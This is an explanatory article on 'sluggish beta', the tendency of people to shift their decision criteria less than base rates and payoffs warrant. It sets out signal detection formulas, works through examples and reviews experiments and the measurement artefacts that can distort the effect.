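# Why people shift their decision criteria less than base rates and payoffs warrant (sluggish beta)

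## What is the optimal criterion, and what does it mean to fall short of it?

When people must make a yes-or-no decision from uncertain evidence and one answer is more likely to be right, or pays better, they should demand less evidence before giving it. People usually shift their demand for evidence in that direction, but by less than the situation warrants, a pattern called "sluggish beta." The benchmark for how far they should shift comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty. Statisticians and researchers on the senses arrived at its modern form at about the same time in the early 1950s, according to Wixted's (2026) encyclopedia entry, *Signal Detection Theory*. Psychologists now apply the theory to memory, medical diagnosis and security screening as well as to the detection of faint lights and tones.

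### Evidence, criterion and beta

A radiologist has to say whether a chest scan shows a tumour. A "yes" is a hit if a tumour is there and a false alarm if it isn't. A "no" is a miss if a tumour is there and a correct rejection if it isn't. The thing the observer is looking for, here the tumour, is called the signal.

*Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter by Landy, describes a model in which the observer reduces everything in a scan to one number, the strength of the evidence. That number varies even among scans that all have a tumour, or all lack one, because images are blurry, bodies differ and nerve cells respond erratically. Scans with a tumour produce higher numbers on average than scans without one, but the two sets overlap. The standard version of the theory treats them as two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the observer's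 sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the scan doesn't help the observer tell whether there is a tumour.

Since the curves overlap, the radiologist needs a cut-off, called the criterion or c, and says "yes" when the evidence is above it and "no" when it is below. Here, c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves. A positive c is strict, meaning the radiologist says "yes" only when the evidence is strong, and a negative c is lenient. Some authors measure from a different point. Landy, for example, measures from the peak of the no-signal curve, which makes his values larger by half of d′.

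An invented memory test in Wixted's entry shows why describing an observer takes two numbers. Participants look at a series of faces, half of which they have seen before, and say which are old. Participant A recognises 84% of the old faces and calls 16% of the new ones old. Participant B recognises 98% of the old faces but calls half of the new ones old. Both have a d′ of 2, so their memories are equally good, even though A is right 84% of the time and B only 74%. They differ only in their criterion, which is at the midpoint for A and one standard deviation to the lenient side for B.

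An experimenter can recover both quantities from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

Beta (β) describes the same cut-off as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable evidence of that strength is when the signal is present than when it is absent. The two curves cross at the midpoint, so β is 1 there, and this is the neutral criterion. From there, β rises as the criterion becomes stricter and falls towards 0 as it becomes more lenient. When the curves are normal and equally wide, ln β = c × d′.

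### The optimal rule

Where should the criterion go? Landy's ideal observer works out, for the evidence in hand, the average value of answering "yes" and the average value of answering "no", and picks the larger. "Yes" comes out ahead once the odds that the signal is present are high enough to justify the risk of a false alarm. Those odds depend on the evidence and also on the base rate, meaning how often signals occur in the first place. Some rearranging with Bayes' rule puts the evidence on one side and everything else on the other, and everything else is the optimal beta:

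Optimal β = [P(no signal) / P(signal)] × [(value of correct rejection − value of false alarm) / (value of hit − value of miss)]

The best criterion then follows as c = ln β / d′.

The first bracket contains the base rates. It is large when signals are rare, so the observer should be strict. The second contains the payoffs. Its numerator is how much better it is to be right than wrong when there is no signal, and its denominator is the same difference when there is one. A heavy penalty for misses makes the denominator large, so the best criterion is lenient. Whether a lean towards one answer is an error therefore depends on the base rates and payoffs. Wixted's participant B, with a beta of about 0.14, would be responding optimally in a test with equal payoffs where about 88% of the faces were old.

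Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(optimal β) = ln(base-rate ratio) + ln(payoff ratio)

Base rates and payoffs each shift the criterion by their own amount, and the two shifts can add up or offset each other. For the radiologist, both may shift it in the same direction. Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, give the example of a patient who smokes. Smoking raises the chance of cancer, and the danger of leaving cancer untreated makes a miss more serious, so both favor a lenient criterion. For Landy's airport baggage screener, the two conflict. Very few bags hold a bomb, which favors a strict criterion, but missing one would be a disaster, which favors a lenient one.

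When payoffs are equal, the criterion that earns the most also produces the most correct answers. When one kind of correct answer pays more than the other, maximizing earnings and maximizing accuracy require different criteria. The ideal observer then sometimes chooses the less probable answer, because the occasional large gain outweighs the extra mistakes.

The optimal criterion also depends on sensitivity, because the formula for c divides by d′. If the optimal beta is 3, the optimal criterion is 0.55 when d′ is 2 and 2.20 when d′ is 0.5. An observer should therefore rely more on base rates and payoffs when the evidence is weaker.

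### A worked example

Suppose d′ is 1, the signal is present on 25% of trials, and the payoffs are equal. No-signal trials outnumber signal trials three to one, so the optimal beta is 3 and the optimal criterion is ln(3) / 1, or 1.10. The table compares this optimum with the neutral criterion and with the criterion of an observer who moves only half the required distance.

| | Neutral | Halfway | Optimal |
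|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion (c) | 0 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Beta | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |
| Hit rate | 69.1% | 48.0% | 27.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 30.9% | 14.7% | 5.5% |
| "Yes" answers, all trials | 40.4% | 23.0% | 11.0% |
| Correct answers, all trials | 69.1% | 76.0% | 77.7% |

Signals occur on a quarter of the trials, but the ideal observer says "yes" on only about 11% and misses nearly three signals in four. This is because the evidence is weak when d′ is 1. No-signal trials are three times as common as signal trials, so most trials that look mildly like a signal are no-signal trials that happened to come out high. Calling them all signals would lose more correct rejections than it would gain in hits.

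### Measuring the shortfall

Locke and colleagues describe an observer's criterion as a blend of the neutral and the optimal one. Their weight on the optimal criterion is the adjustment fraction, α:

c = (1 − α) × neutral criterion + α × optimal criterion

With the neutral criterion at zero, α is the observer's shift divided by the optimal shift. An α of 1 is optimal, an α of 0 means no shift, and anything in between is under-adjustment. The halfway observer in the table has an α of 0.5. The calculation has to use c or the logarithm of beta, because raw beta would exaggerate the shortfall. On that scale, the halfway observer's 1.73 is only 37% of the way from 1 to 3.

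A single fraction assumes that people respond equally well to base rates and to payoffs. To drop that assumption, Locke and colleagues give each its own fraction:

c = (1/d′) × [α_p × ln(base-rate ratio) + α_v × ln(payoff ratio)]

Here α_p is the fraction for base rates (prior probabilities) and α_v the fraction for payoffs (values). Separating them can matter a good deal when base rates and payoffs shift the criterion in opposite directions. Suppose the signal still appears on 25% of trials and d′ is still 1, but a correct response is worth nine times as much on a signal trial as on a no-signal trial. Base rates raise the optimal criterion by 1.10 and payoffs lower it by 2.20, so the optimum is −1.10, on the lenient side. An observer with an α_p of 0.8 and an α_v of 0.4 would shift the criterion up by 0.88 and down by 0.88, which leaves it at neutral, exactly where it would be if the observer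 had ignored both base rates and payoffs. If α_v were any lower, the criterion would be on the strict side, whereas ordinary under-adjustment would leave it between neutral and the optimum.

For the ideal observer, the shifts in the criterion due to base rates and payoffs add together. Locke and colleagues noted that no experiment had yet confirmed this in people. They therefore also tested a version of their model with a third fraction, for conditions in which base rates and payoffs are both unequal.

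Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, reanalysed a task in which people told a high tone from a low one and earned four times as much for correctly naming the high one. Treating the high tone as the signal, the optimal beta is 1/4. The tones were easy to tell apart, with a d′ of about 3.5, so the optimal criterion was only slightly lenient, at −0.4. Participants without symptoms of low mood or anxiety had an average criterion of −0.13, which gives an α of about a third. Those with symptoms averaged 0.05, just on the conservative side of neutral, so their α was slightly negative.

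Small values like 0.05 raise a practical difficulty, because an observer may consistently favour one answer for reasons unrelated to base rates or payoffs. In the experiment by Locke and colleagues, people judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right, and someone whose sense of vertical was slightly off would favour one side in every condition. The model therefore includes a term for each person's own bias, and α is measured relative to that bias. Another solution is to measure how far the criterion moves between two conditions, since a constant bias cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, do this for people working with an alarm. The operator should be more lenient when the alarm sounds than when it stays silent, and their measure is the actual difference in ln β between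 the two situations divided by the optimal difference.

### Too many alarms or too few

Under-adjustment can make an observer too lenient or too strict, because it places the criterion between neutral and the optimum, and the optimum can lie on either side of neutral. In the worked example, the optimum is strict, so the halfway observer is too lenient and says "yes" on 23% of trials when 11% would be best. If the base rate is reversed, so that the signal is present on 75% of trials, the optimal criterion becomes −1.10. The halfway observer is then too strict, saying "yes" on 77% of trials, compared with 89% for the ideal observer.

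When base rates and payoffs conflict, the direction of the error may depend on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose one bag in a thousand contains a weapon. If being right about a dangerous bag matters 100 times as much as being right about a harmless one, optimal beta is about 10, and a screener who under-adjusts will stop too many bags. If it matters 10,000 times as much, optimal beta is about 0.1, and the same screener will stop too few, even with the same α for both base rates and payoffs.

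### What "conservative" means

Under-adjustment is usually called "conservatism", and Locke and Robinson use the word this way, for a criterion between neutral and optimal. They describe the pattern as common in healthy observers, and *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* has since replicated it. "Conservatism" also has two other meanings in related work.

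One sense of "conservative" is reluctance to say "yes". Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, call a criterion conservative when c is positive. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on why people on long watches miss things, also calls a criterion conservative when an observer holds back from reporting a signal. Landy uses the word this way too. The two senses can contradict each other. The halfway observer in the worked example is conservative in Locke and Robinson's sense but, compared with the ideal observer, not conservative enough in Landy's.

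The other meaning comes from the psychologist Ward Edwards, who in 1968 described how people revise probabilities too little when new evidence arrives. His best-known illustration uses two bags of poker chips, one with 700 red and 300 blue, the other with 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. The chance that this is the mostly red bag is about 97%, but people tend to estimate it at between 70% and 80%.

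In a task with unequal base rates, Edwards's error on its own would have the opposite effect from sluggish beta, although both can look like a general reluctance to move. A radiologist who underweighted the scan but gave the base rate its full weight would need unusually strong evidence from the scan to outweigh the base rate, and so would set the criterion too far from neutral. If the scan got half its proper weight, α would be 2.

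### Where the name comes from

The term "sluggish beta" is used mainly in human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures. Meyer and Kuchar take it from the fourth edition (2013) of *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, a textbook by Christopher Wickens and colleagues. But Chi and Drury had already used the phrase "the sluggish beta phenomenon" in *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?* (1998), as something their readers would recognise. In their study, ten people accepted or rejected computer-drawn microchips under different defect rates and payoffs. An earlier edition of the Wickens textbook, which first appeared in 1984, is a plausible source, but who coined the phrase remains uncertain.

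The word "sluggish" is a little misleading because it suggests slowness. The usual measures of sluggish beta concern how far an observer shifts the criterion, and an observer can shift it immediately but not far enough. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) uses "sluggish" in this sense to describe people who respond to an automated aid's advice on each trial by shifting their criterion in the right direction, but by less than the advice warrants.

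## What have the experiments found?

Early researchers tested signal detection theory by keeping the signal the same and changing how often it appeared or how much each answer paid. The theory predicted that observers' criteria would move but their sensitivity would not. The criteria did move, but usually not far enough. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018), a review of how people's judgements of sights and sounds depart from the ideal, cites reports of this shortfall going back to a 1956 paper by Tanner on base rates.

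### Three early observers

Green and Swets's 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, contains data from one observer who was tested at several base rates with equal payoffs, and under several payoff schemes with a base rate of 50%. Galanter and Holman (1967) made the same comparison with two more observers. Dusoir (1978) compared all three observers in *Kubovy on "A possible basis for conservatism in signal detection and probabilistic categorization tasks"*, and the betas below are derived from the figures in that paper. The betas for Galanter and Holman's observers are approximate because Dusoir fitted lines to their graphs by eye.

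| Trials with a signal | Optimal beta | Green and Swets's observer | Galanter and Holman's observer 1 | Galanter and Holman's observer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 2.33 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| 70% | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

At every unequal base rate, all three observers shifted their criteria in the right direction, but by much less than was optimal. Comparing the 10% condition with the 90% condition cancels out each observer's own bias. Between those conditions, the observers covered 35% to 38% of the distance between the two optimal betas on a log scale.

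With equal payoffs, an ideal observer says "yes" once a signal is at least as likely as not. Green and Swets's observer said "yes" at a probability of only about 20% when 10% of trials had a signal, but required about 80% when 90% of trials had one.

The three observers differed in whether they under-adjusted more to payoffs or to base rates. In one of Galanter and Holman's schemes, 15 times as much was at stake on one kind of trial as on the other. Observer 1 reached a beta of 1.9 under this scheme, compared with 2.4 for a base-rate ratio of only 9 to 1. Observer 2 under-adjusted to base rates and payoffs by roughly the same fraction. Green and Swets's observer fell further short for base rates than for payoffs. Kubovy had reported the opposite in 1977, but Dusoir noticed that Kubovy had swapped the two sets of data. Dusoir concluded that any explanation of the difference must allow the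 shortfall to be larger for either base rates or payoffs.

In 1966, Ulehla told observers the probabilities before each trial, but they still shifted their criteria too little. Locke and colleagues count this study among those that found a larger shortfall for payoffs than for base rates.

Dusoir also collected twelve sets of data in which sensitivity (d′) varied while base rates and payoffs stayed fixed. An ideal observer would keep beta constant as the task got easier or harder, because optimal beta doesn't depend on d′. But in six of the sets, the rank correlation between d′ and beta was above 0.5. An adjustment fraction measured at one level of difficulty may therefore not hold at another.

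### The usual pattern

Later experiments on base rates mostly follow one of two designs. In the first, the experimenter keeps the base rate the same throughout long blocks of trials and usually leaves people to discover it. People might under-adjust in this design only because they haven't worked out the base rate yet or don't quite believe it. In the second design, which Ulehla used, the experimenter announces the probabilities before every trial. Rahnev and Denison found that people typically under-adjust in both designs, so slow learning probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

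People also under-adjust to payoffs, usually by more than they under-adjust to base rates. Bohil and Maddox found this in *Category discriminability, base-rate, and payoff effects in perceptual categorization*, as did Healy and Kubovy in 1981 and Ackermann and Landy in 2015. Adding a penalty for wrong answers increases the shortfall, even when the experimenter chooses the amounts so that the optimal criterion stays the same. Payoffs can also move the criterion when they shouldn't. Paying three cents instead of one for every correct answer leaves the optimum unchanged because all the stakes rise together, yet larger rewards and punishments make people more willing to report a signal.

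Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers. Maddox is an author of at least ten of the fifteen papers that Rahnev and Denison cite for under-adjustment to payoffs, and of at least six of the ten they cite for base rates in long blocks. Other laboratories ran the studies that announced probabilities trial by trial, so the basic finding doesn't depend on that group. But the finding about penalties does, because Maddox is an author of all three papers cited for it.

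Rahnev and Denison also report that people become less optimal as base rates and payoffs become more extreme. Part of this is arithmetic, because someone who always covers 40% of the distance to the optimum will fall further short when that distance is larger. There is a separate effect only if the fraction itself falls, and the early data are mixed on that. Between base rates of 30% and 70%, Galanter and Holman's observers covered 52% and 46% of the distance, compared with 38% and 35% between 10% and 90%. Green and Swets's observer hardly changed, from 38% to 36%. For payoffs, the fraction rose when the ratio of the stakes increased from 15 to 25, from about 20% to 30% for observer 1 and from 28% to 37% for observer 2.

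### Shifting too far

A few experiments found the opposite error. Maddox and Bohil (1998), in *Overestimation of base-rate differences in complex perceptual categories*, had people sort circles or rectangles into two categories over several sessions. The rectangles varied in height and width. The categories overlapped, so even someone with perfect eyesight would have made mistakes, and knowing which category was more common would have helped. In the unequal conditions, one category appeared two or three times as often as the other. Everyone used the base rates, but most people used them too much, giving an adjustment fraction above 1. Maddox had already found this in many people in 1995, with categories that a straight line could divide.

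Maddox and Bohil argued that the early experiments could not settle how well people use base rates, because many had tested people with little practice and then averaged their results, and an average can show a pattern that no individual shows. Rahnev and Denison's reanalysis of an experiment suggests that the concern about averaging is reasonable. In the experiment, 17 people judged the tilt of a pattern on four days, with both tilts equally common. Groups in such experiments usually look almost unbiased on average, but in 57 of the 68 sessions the individual had a statistically significant bias towards one answer.

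Averaging cannot explain the results of the three early observers, though, because each of them shifted the criterion too little. Maddox and Bohil inferred that people overestimated the base-rate difference, but their model assumes that people know the shapes of the two categories accurately. Someone who knew the base rates perfectly but gave too little weight to each rectangle's dimensions would set the same excessive criterion. This is Edwards's error, the reluctance to revise probabilities in response to evidence. In later experiments, Maddox and Bohil mostly found that people adjusted too little to base rates.

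For payoffs, the main exception to under-adjustment comes from two monkeys that Feng and colleagues (2009) trained over a very large number of sessions. Both monkeys shifted their criteria by extreme amounts. Long training might have eliminated their under-adjustment, but two animals are too few to establish that, and people rarely get so much practice.

### Base rates and payoffs together

Most experiments change the base rates or the payoffs. Locke and colleagues changed both, separately and together, in the task described earlier, where people judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right. Ten people took part, including three of the researchers. The experimenters first adjusted the tilt for each person to bring d′ to about 1, and the average tilt needed was only 0.6 degrees. Each participant then completed seven sessions on different days, one for each combination of base rates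 and payoffs. Each session had 700 trials, and the experimenters discarded the first 100 as practice.

Right tilts made up 25%, 50% or 75% of trials. Correct answers earned three points for either tilt, or four for one and two for the other, and wrong answers earned nothing. The experimenters explained the base rates and payoffs before each session, repeated them every 50 trials and gave feedback after every answer. A leaderboard encouraged participants to compete, and each received a cash bonus of up to $20, based on their winnings from one randomly chosen trial per session. The experimenters probably could have done little more to help people find the best criterion.

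Eight of the ten participants still under-adjusted to both base rates and payoffs. Five of those eight under-adjusted significantly more to payoffs, and one significantly more to base rates. Another participant consistently moved the criterion in the wrong direction. Across the group, the difference between base rates and payoffs was not statistically significant, which may reflect the small sample. The two conditions also weren't quite comparable, since the base-rate ratio was 3 to 1 and the payoff ratio only 2 to 1.

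Whenever base rates and payoffs were both unequal, the rarer tilt earned more, so the two called for shifts in opposite directions. For someone with a d′ of 1, base rates alone call for a shift of 1.10 towards the more common tilt and payoffs alone for a shift of 0.69 back again, so the optimum is 0.41 from neutral. Most participants stopped short of it, but three went past. A person can go past the optimum while under-adjusting to both base rates and payoffs. For example, someone who made 80% of the shift for base rates and 30% of the shift for payoffs would land 0.67 from neutral.

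According to the theory, the shift in these mixed sessions should equal the sum of the shifts for base rates and payoffs alone. On average it didn't (p = 0.039), and the best model for the group included a third adjustment fraction for the mixed sessions. But the best individual models included that fraction for only four of the ten participants, and Locke and colleagues called the result about as inconclusive as earlier tests of the same prediction. They also noted that everyone had started with equal base rates and payoffs, which might have anchored people to the neutral criterion. That anchoring could explain some of the under-adjustment, but not why the shifts didn't add up.

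### A larger experiment

For *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng and colleagues recruited 319 people online, far more than in the older laboratory studies. Two squares of dots appeared side by side for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and the other with 85, and participants said which had more. On some trials, a cue showed that one side was three times as likely to be correct. On others, it showed that a correct answer would earn three points on one side and one point on the other. The cue came before the dots in some blocks and after them in others. Because the optimal beta was the same for both kinds of cue, this experiment compares probabilities and rewards more fairly than the one by Locke and colleagues.

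In the table, "right" is the signal, so a cue favouring the left calls for a positive criterion and a cue favouring the right calls for a negative one.

| Cue | Side favoured | Median criterion | Median optimum | Approximate α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, before the dots | Left | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| | Right | −0.55 | −0.79 | 0.70 |
| Probability, after the dots | Left | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
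| | Right | −0.67 | −0.91 | 0.74 |
| Reward, before the dots | Left | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| | Right | −0.23 | −0.67 | 0.34 |
| Reward, after the dots | Left | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| | Right | −0.23 | −0.74 | 0.31 |

People shifted their criteria roughly three quarters of the optimal amount in response to probabilities and a third in response to rewards. This difference was highly significant whether the cue came before or after the dots. Criteria shifted slightly more when the cue came after the dots, but that could easily have been due to chance.

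These fractions are rough. Each is a ratio of two medians, which is not the same as the median of the individual fractions, because the person in the middle of one list may be far from the middle of the other. The individual optima are also noisy, because each comes from about 50 trials and the formula gives an enormous optimal criterion when someone's measured d′ is close to zero.

The experimenters also could not calculate a criterion for anyone with a hit rate or false-alarm rate of exactly 0 or 1, so they left those people out of the analysis. People who follow a cue closely are the most likely to have such rates, so excluding them probably lowers the fractions, especially for probability cues. The pattern of shifts looked much the same when the experimenters included them and applied a standard correction.

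Participants were told that the odds of the probability cue being right were 3 to 1, but it was right only 66% of the time, so the true odds were about 2 to 1. Under the true odds, the optimal criteria are about 40% smaller, and participants shifted theirs roughly 1.15 to 1.31 times as far as was optimal. They under-adjusted only relative to the stated odds. The stated odds seem the better benchmark, because participants got no feedback after each trial and placed their criteria in the same way in both halves of the experiment. Still, participants would have been right to distrust the cue a little. The reward cues were accurate, and participants fell much further short of the optimal shift with them.

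The three versions of each cue appeared in random order within a block, so participants had to keep switching criteria, which may have made those criteria more similar. Rahnev and Denison describe experiments by Gorea and Sagi in which people who needed separate criteria for faint and bright targets seemed to use a single compromise criterion. Locke's participants kept the same base rates and payoffs for an entire session, and most still shifted their criteria too little, so switching explains at most part of the shortfall.

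Zheng and colleagues also included a condition without cues, in which participants rated their confidence as high if they thought they had at least a 75% chance of being right. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1, so the same formula gives the amount of evidence a high rating requires. The median thresholds were 0.73 and −0.82, while the optimal ones were 2.00 and −2.22, so people were claiming high confidence on much too little evidence. Locke and colleagues also collected confidence ratings. Some of their participants shifted their confidence thresholds when the base rates or payoffs changed, and all of these participants carried the shortfall in their criteria over to their confidence.

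### When the evidence is almost worthless

The weaker the evidence, the further people should move their criterion from neutral. If the evidence is almost worthless, they do best to give the favoured answer every time. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015) tested whether people would do this in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*. Their participants studied 70 computer-generated figures and then tried to pick them out from new ones. The figures shared a small stock of bodies, hairstyles and clothes, so they were almost impossible to tell apart, and the average d′ in the first experiment was 0.13.

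In one task, 70% of the figures were old in some test blocks and 30% in others. The experimenters told participants which kind each block was and advised them to give the more common answer when unsure. With a d′ of 0.13, the optimal criterion is more than six standard deviations from neutral, which in practice means always giving the more common answer. Participants who got no feedback moved their criterion only about 0.3 standard deviations. At their average criterion in the mostly old blocks, they would have been right about 59% of the time, whereas always answering "old" would have given 70%. Feedback after each answer doubled the shift, but accuracy was still only about 62%.

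In the other task, participants imagined they were on a security patrol, looking for the suspicious people they had studied. On some patrols, a "suspicious" verdict meant only questioning and a search, and the instructions stressed that nobody suspicious should get through. On others, it meant pursuit and probable injury, and the instructions stressed that no innocent person should be accused. Without feedback, participants let through 31% of the suspicious people on the first kind of patrol and accused 39% of the innocent people on the second, despite having just read that these errors were unacceptable. These numbers don't give an adjustment fraction, because the instructions didn't say exactly how much worse one error was than the other.

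Oddly, feedback raised the miss rate by about ten percentage points on patrols where misses mattered most. Only 30% of the people on patrol were suspicious. Kantner and colleagues suspected that participants learned from the feedback that people were mostly innocent, and so said "innocent" more often to get more answers right, even though the instructions told them to worry about misses. In a second experiment, where 50% of the people were suspicious, feedback reduced misses.

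That experiment, with 234 students, also paid 10 cents for every correct answer. In some blocks a miss cost 20 cents and a false alarm nothing, and in others the costs were reversed. Always giving the safe answer would have earned an average of 5 cents a trial. Without feedback, participants' average criterion in the blocks that penalised misses would have earned just under 3 cents a trial. Participants shifted their criteria about as far for payoffs as for base rates, both with and without feedback, which is another exception to the rule that payoffs produce a larger shortfall. Individuals varied widely, with almost no shift in 46 of 468 tests and the largest shifts the task allowed in 22.

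Kantner and colleagues think that people rely too heavily on their own impressions, even poor ones, because they would rather try to get each answer right than follow a rule that ignores what is in front of them. The idea goes back to Green and Swets, who wrote that "the observer tends to avoid extreme criteria" and suspected a social reason. They suggested that people in a hearing experiment know the experimenter is interested in hearing, and may feel irresponsible giving answers they could have given just as well without listening.

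A simpler explanation is that people overestimate how good their evidence is. The optimal criterion moves closer to neutral as d′ rises, so anyone who overestimates their own d′ will under-adjust. Locke and colleagues considered this explanation for their tilt task, but noted that it can't explain why some people under-adjust more for payoffs than for base rates unless they also misjudge their ability by different amounts in the two cases. In Kantner's memory task, the overestimate would have to be huge. A shift of 0.3 would be optimal for someone with very good memory (a d′ of about 2.8), but these participants could tell that they were mostly guessing.

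In the third experiment, 91 students did two patrols, one of them with no memory of the suspicious people to rely on. For that patrol, the experimenters said that an equipment failure had prevented the students from seeing these people beforehand, and that clothing, skin colour, posture and expression were uninformative. Participants still made the forbidden error on at least 24% of the relevant trials, and some later admitted judging by appearance because they had "nothing else to go on".

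Removing the study phase did help some participants. Sixteen people eliminated one or both of the forbidden errors on the patrol without a study phase, compared with two on the ordinary patrol. Thirteen of the sixteen had done the ordinary patrol first, and Kantner and colleagues suggest that the contrast made it obvious to these participants that there was nothing to remember.

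## Is the shortfall real, or a product of how it is measured?

An adjustment fraction compares a person's criterion with an optimum that the experimenter calculates from what Rahnev and Denison call standard assumptions. These are that the evidence is normally distributed and doesn't depend on earlier trials, that observers accept the base rates and payoffs the experimenter sets, and that they try to earn as much as possible. If one of these is false, people can appear to under-adjust when their criterion is optimal, or a real shortfall can go unnoticed.

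### Errors in measuring sensitivity

Because the optimal criterion is ln β / d′, underestimating d′ makes the computed optimum too extreme and lowers α. Random errors in d′ can also lower α, even if they average zero. Suppose an observer has a d′ of 1, the optimal beta is 3, and the observer's criterion is exactly right at 1.10. If one session gives a d′ of 0.5 and another gives 1.5, the computed optima are 2.20 and 0.73. Their average is 1.46, so the observer seems to have moved only 75% of the way to the optimum. Averaging the two sessions' adjustment fractions, 0.5 and 1.5, would have given the correct value of 1.

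Random error in d′ matters most when trials are few. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, each biased cue appeared on only about 50 trials per person, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.4 in d′. Zheng and colleagues compared medians, which a few very large optimal criteria hardly affect. The tilt experiment by Locke and colleagues had 600 usable trials per session, which reduces the standard error to about 0.1, and most participants still under-adjusted. Random error in d′ therefore can't explain the general finding.

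A systematic error is harder to rule out. Zheng and colleagues calculated the optimum for each biased cue using d′ from the trials with that cue, and d′ was lower on those trials than on trials with a neutral cue. The average drop was about 0.32 for probability cues shown before the dots and 0.19 for those shown after. For reward cues, the drops were 0.16 and 0.11. Using d′ from the neutral trials instead would raise α from 0.70–0.79 to roughly 0.85–0.93 for probabilities, but only from 0.28–0.41 to 0.30–0.44 for rewards. The right d′ to use depends on why it dropped, and an unsteady criterion is one possible reason.

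### When signals vary more than their absence

The formulas for c and d′ assume that the signal and no-signal curves are equally wide. When people try to detect something faint, the signal curve is usually wider. One likely reason is that nerve cells fire more variably when they fire more.

A single hit rate and false-alarm rate can't show how wide the curves are. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, got several pairs of rates from each person by treating faster answers as more certain and moving the cut-off between fast and slow. Across 11 sets of visual detection data, the signal curve was on average 1.43 times as wide as the no-signal curve by this method and 1.52 times as wide by the usual method, which uses confidence ratings.

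They then calculated a corrected sensitivity, d_a, which divides the distance between the peaks by the root-mean-square of the two standard deviations. Ordinary d′ averaged 1.85, 36% above the d_a from response times and 29% above the d_a from confidence. The gap was larger for people with stricter criteria. Unequal widths may not explain the whole gap, because response times and confidence often carry less information about accuracy than the standard theory predicts, which also lowers d_a.

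An inflated d′ would hide under-adjustment by making the computed optimum too small. But a difference in width between the signal and no-signal curves also moves the best cut-off. The table shows what the ordinary formulas would give for an ideal observer who has equal payoffs and uses the best single cut-off. The signal curve is 1.5 times as wide as the no-signal curve, and its peak is 1.5 no-signal standard deviations higher.

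| Trials with a signal | Measured d′ | Measured c | Computed optimum | Apparent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| 50% | 1.32 | 0.31 | 0 | not defined |
| 75% | 0.89 | −0.78 | −1.24 | 0.63 |

This observer makes no mistakes but seems to over-adjust when signals are rare and under-adjust when they are common. An experiment that tested only common signals could therefore appear to show a shortfall that didn't exist.

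Comparing two conditions on the log-beta scale removes the problem, because the ordinary formulas overstate ln β by the same amount wherever the cut-off is. That amount is the logarithm of the ratio of the widths, here 0.41. Subtracting one condition from the other cancels the error, and the observer in the table then gets an α of exactly 1. The three early observers covered only 35% to 38% of the distance on this scale, so unequal widths are unlikely to explain their shortfall. Unequal widths are also less of a concern when people choose between two similar stimuli, such as left and right tilts, as Miyoshi and colleagues point out.

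### A criterion that wobbles

The standard theory also assumes that the criterion stays fixed, but people's answers depend on earlier trials, and people usually repeat their previous answer more often than they should. *Signal detection with criterion noise* (Benjamin, Diaz and Wee, 2009) applied a model with a variable criterion to recognition memory. *Bootstrap Markov chain Monte Carlo and optimal solutions* (Kochanski and Rosner, 2010) describes a more general model for rating tasks, in which the observer draws a new value for each criterion from its own bell curve on every trial. Standard signal detection theory is the special case in which those curves have no width.

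Suppose an observer's criterion is optimal on average but varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation σ times that of the evidence. This variability divides both the measured d′ and the measured c by √(1 + σ²). Because the computed optimum is inversely proportional to the measured d′, it grows by the same factor, so the apparent α is 1 / (1 + σ²). The table uses a true d′ of 1 and an optimal beta of 3.

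| Wobble (σ) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Measured d′ | Measured c | Computed optimum | Apparent α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5% | 5.5% | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 29.6% | 7.6% | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.23 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 33.6% | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.78 | 1.55 | 0.50 |

The shortfall is an artefact in the sense that people are not reluctant to shift, because their average criterion is where it would be best for an observer whose criterion never varied. But people who can't keep their criterion steady would earn more by setting its average further out, at 1.37 rather than 1.10 in the middle row. They therefore lose points even if they have worked out the best criterion for the evidence.

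A yes-or-no answer depends only on whether the evidence is above the criterion, so one condition can't show which of the two is varying. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared neutral and biased cues. Their model fixes the neutral criterion and lets the distance of a biased criterion from it vary lognormally. A criterion further from neutral varies more, so d′ should drop more for people who shift further. It did in four of the five conditions, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.44, but not for probability cues shown after the dots. The estimated noise did not differ significantly between any two conditions, so there is no sign that noisier criteria caused the larger shortfall for rewards.

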